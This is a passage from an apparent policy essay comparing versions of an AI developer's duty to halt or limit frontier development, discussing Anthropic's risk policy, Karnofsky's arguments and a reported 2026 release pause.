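| Version of the duty | What the company must do | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Not entering | Stay out of the race, or leave it | None |
| Not pushing the frontier | Build nothing more capable than what others have already released | None |
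| Stopping at a stated risk | Halt when it can't keep the risk below a set level | Anthropic until 2026, and now only with a clear lead; OpenAI and Meta in 2025, with allowances for what others had released |
| Stopping if others do | Halt when its competitors agree to halt | None outright; Anthropic in part |

Not entering the race is easiest before a company has staff and customers. The equivalent for an existing developer is to leave. Leaving protects people from the developer's own future systems but gives up any influence it has as a competitor.

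A company that merely stops pushing the frontier keeps its business and can still study fairly powerful models. It also no longer exposes people to the dangers of being first. But if it stays close behind the leader, the leader may still hurry, so the company would have to stay well behind and tell its rivals so. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its policy requires it to discuss the benefits of advancing the frontier, but not to refrain from advancing it.

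Most people took Anthropic to have promised in 2023 that it would *stop at a stated risk*. Such a promise needs a limit that someone can apply, preferably someone outside the company, given the pressures Karnofsky describes. Anthropic can also pause without a promise, and it has done so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. This supports Karnofsky's view that a flexible policy still allows restraint. But a company can withhold models from the public while still training them or using them internally, and it can end a voluntary pause when it chooses.

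*Stopping if others do* requires nothing of a company until its competitors agree, so it is the hardest version to refuse. A company that rejects it can't say that it races only because the others won't stop. Karnofsky writes that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but the policy contains no general promise to join one. The policy's first competitor-related commitment would still apply if every rival verifiably stopped before building a highly capable model. Anthropic would then have a clear lead and would have to delay its own model until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained.
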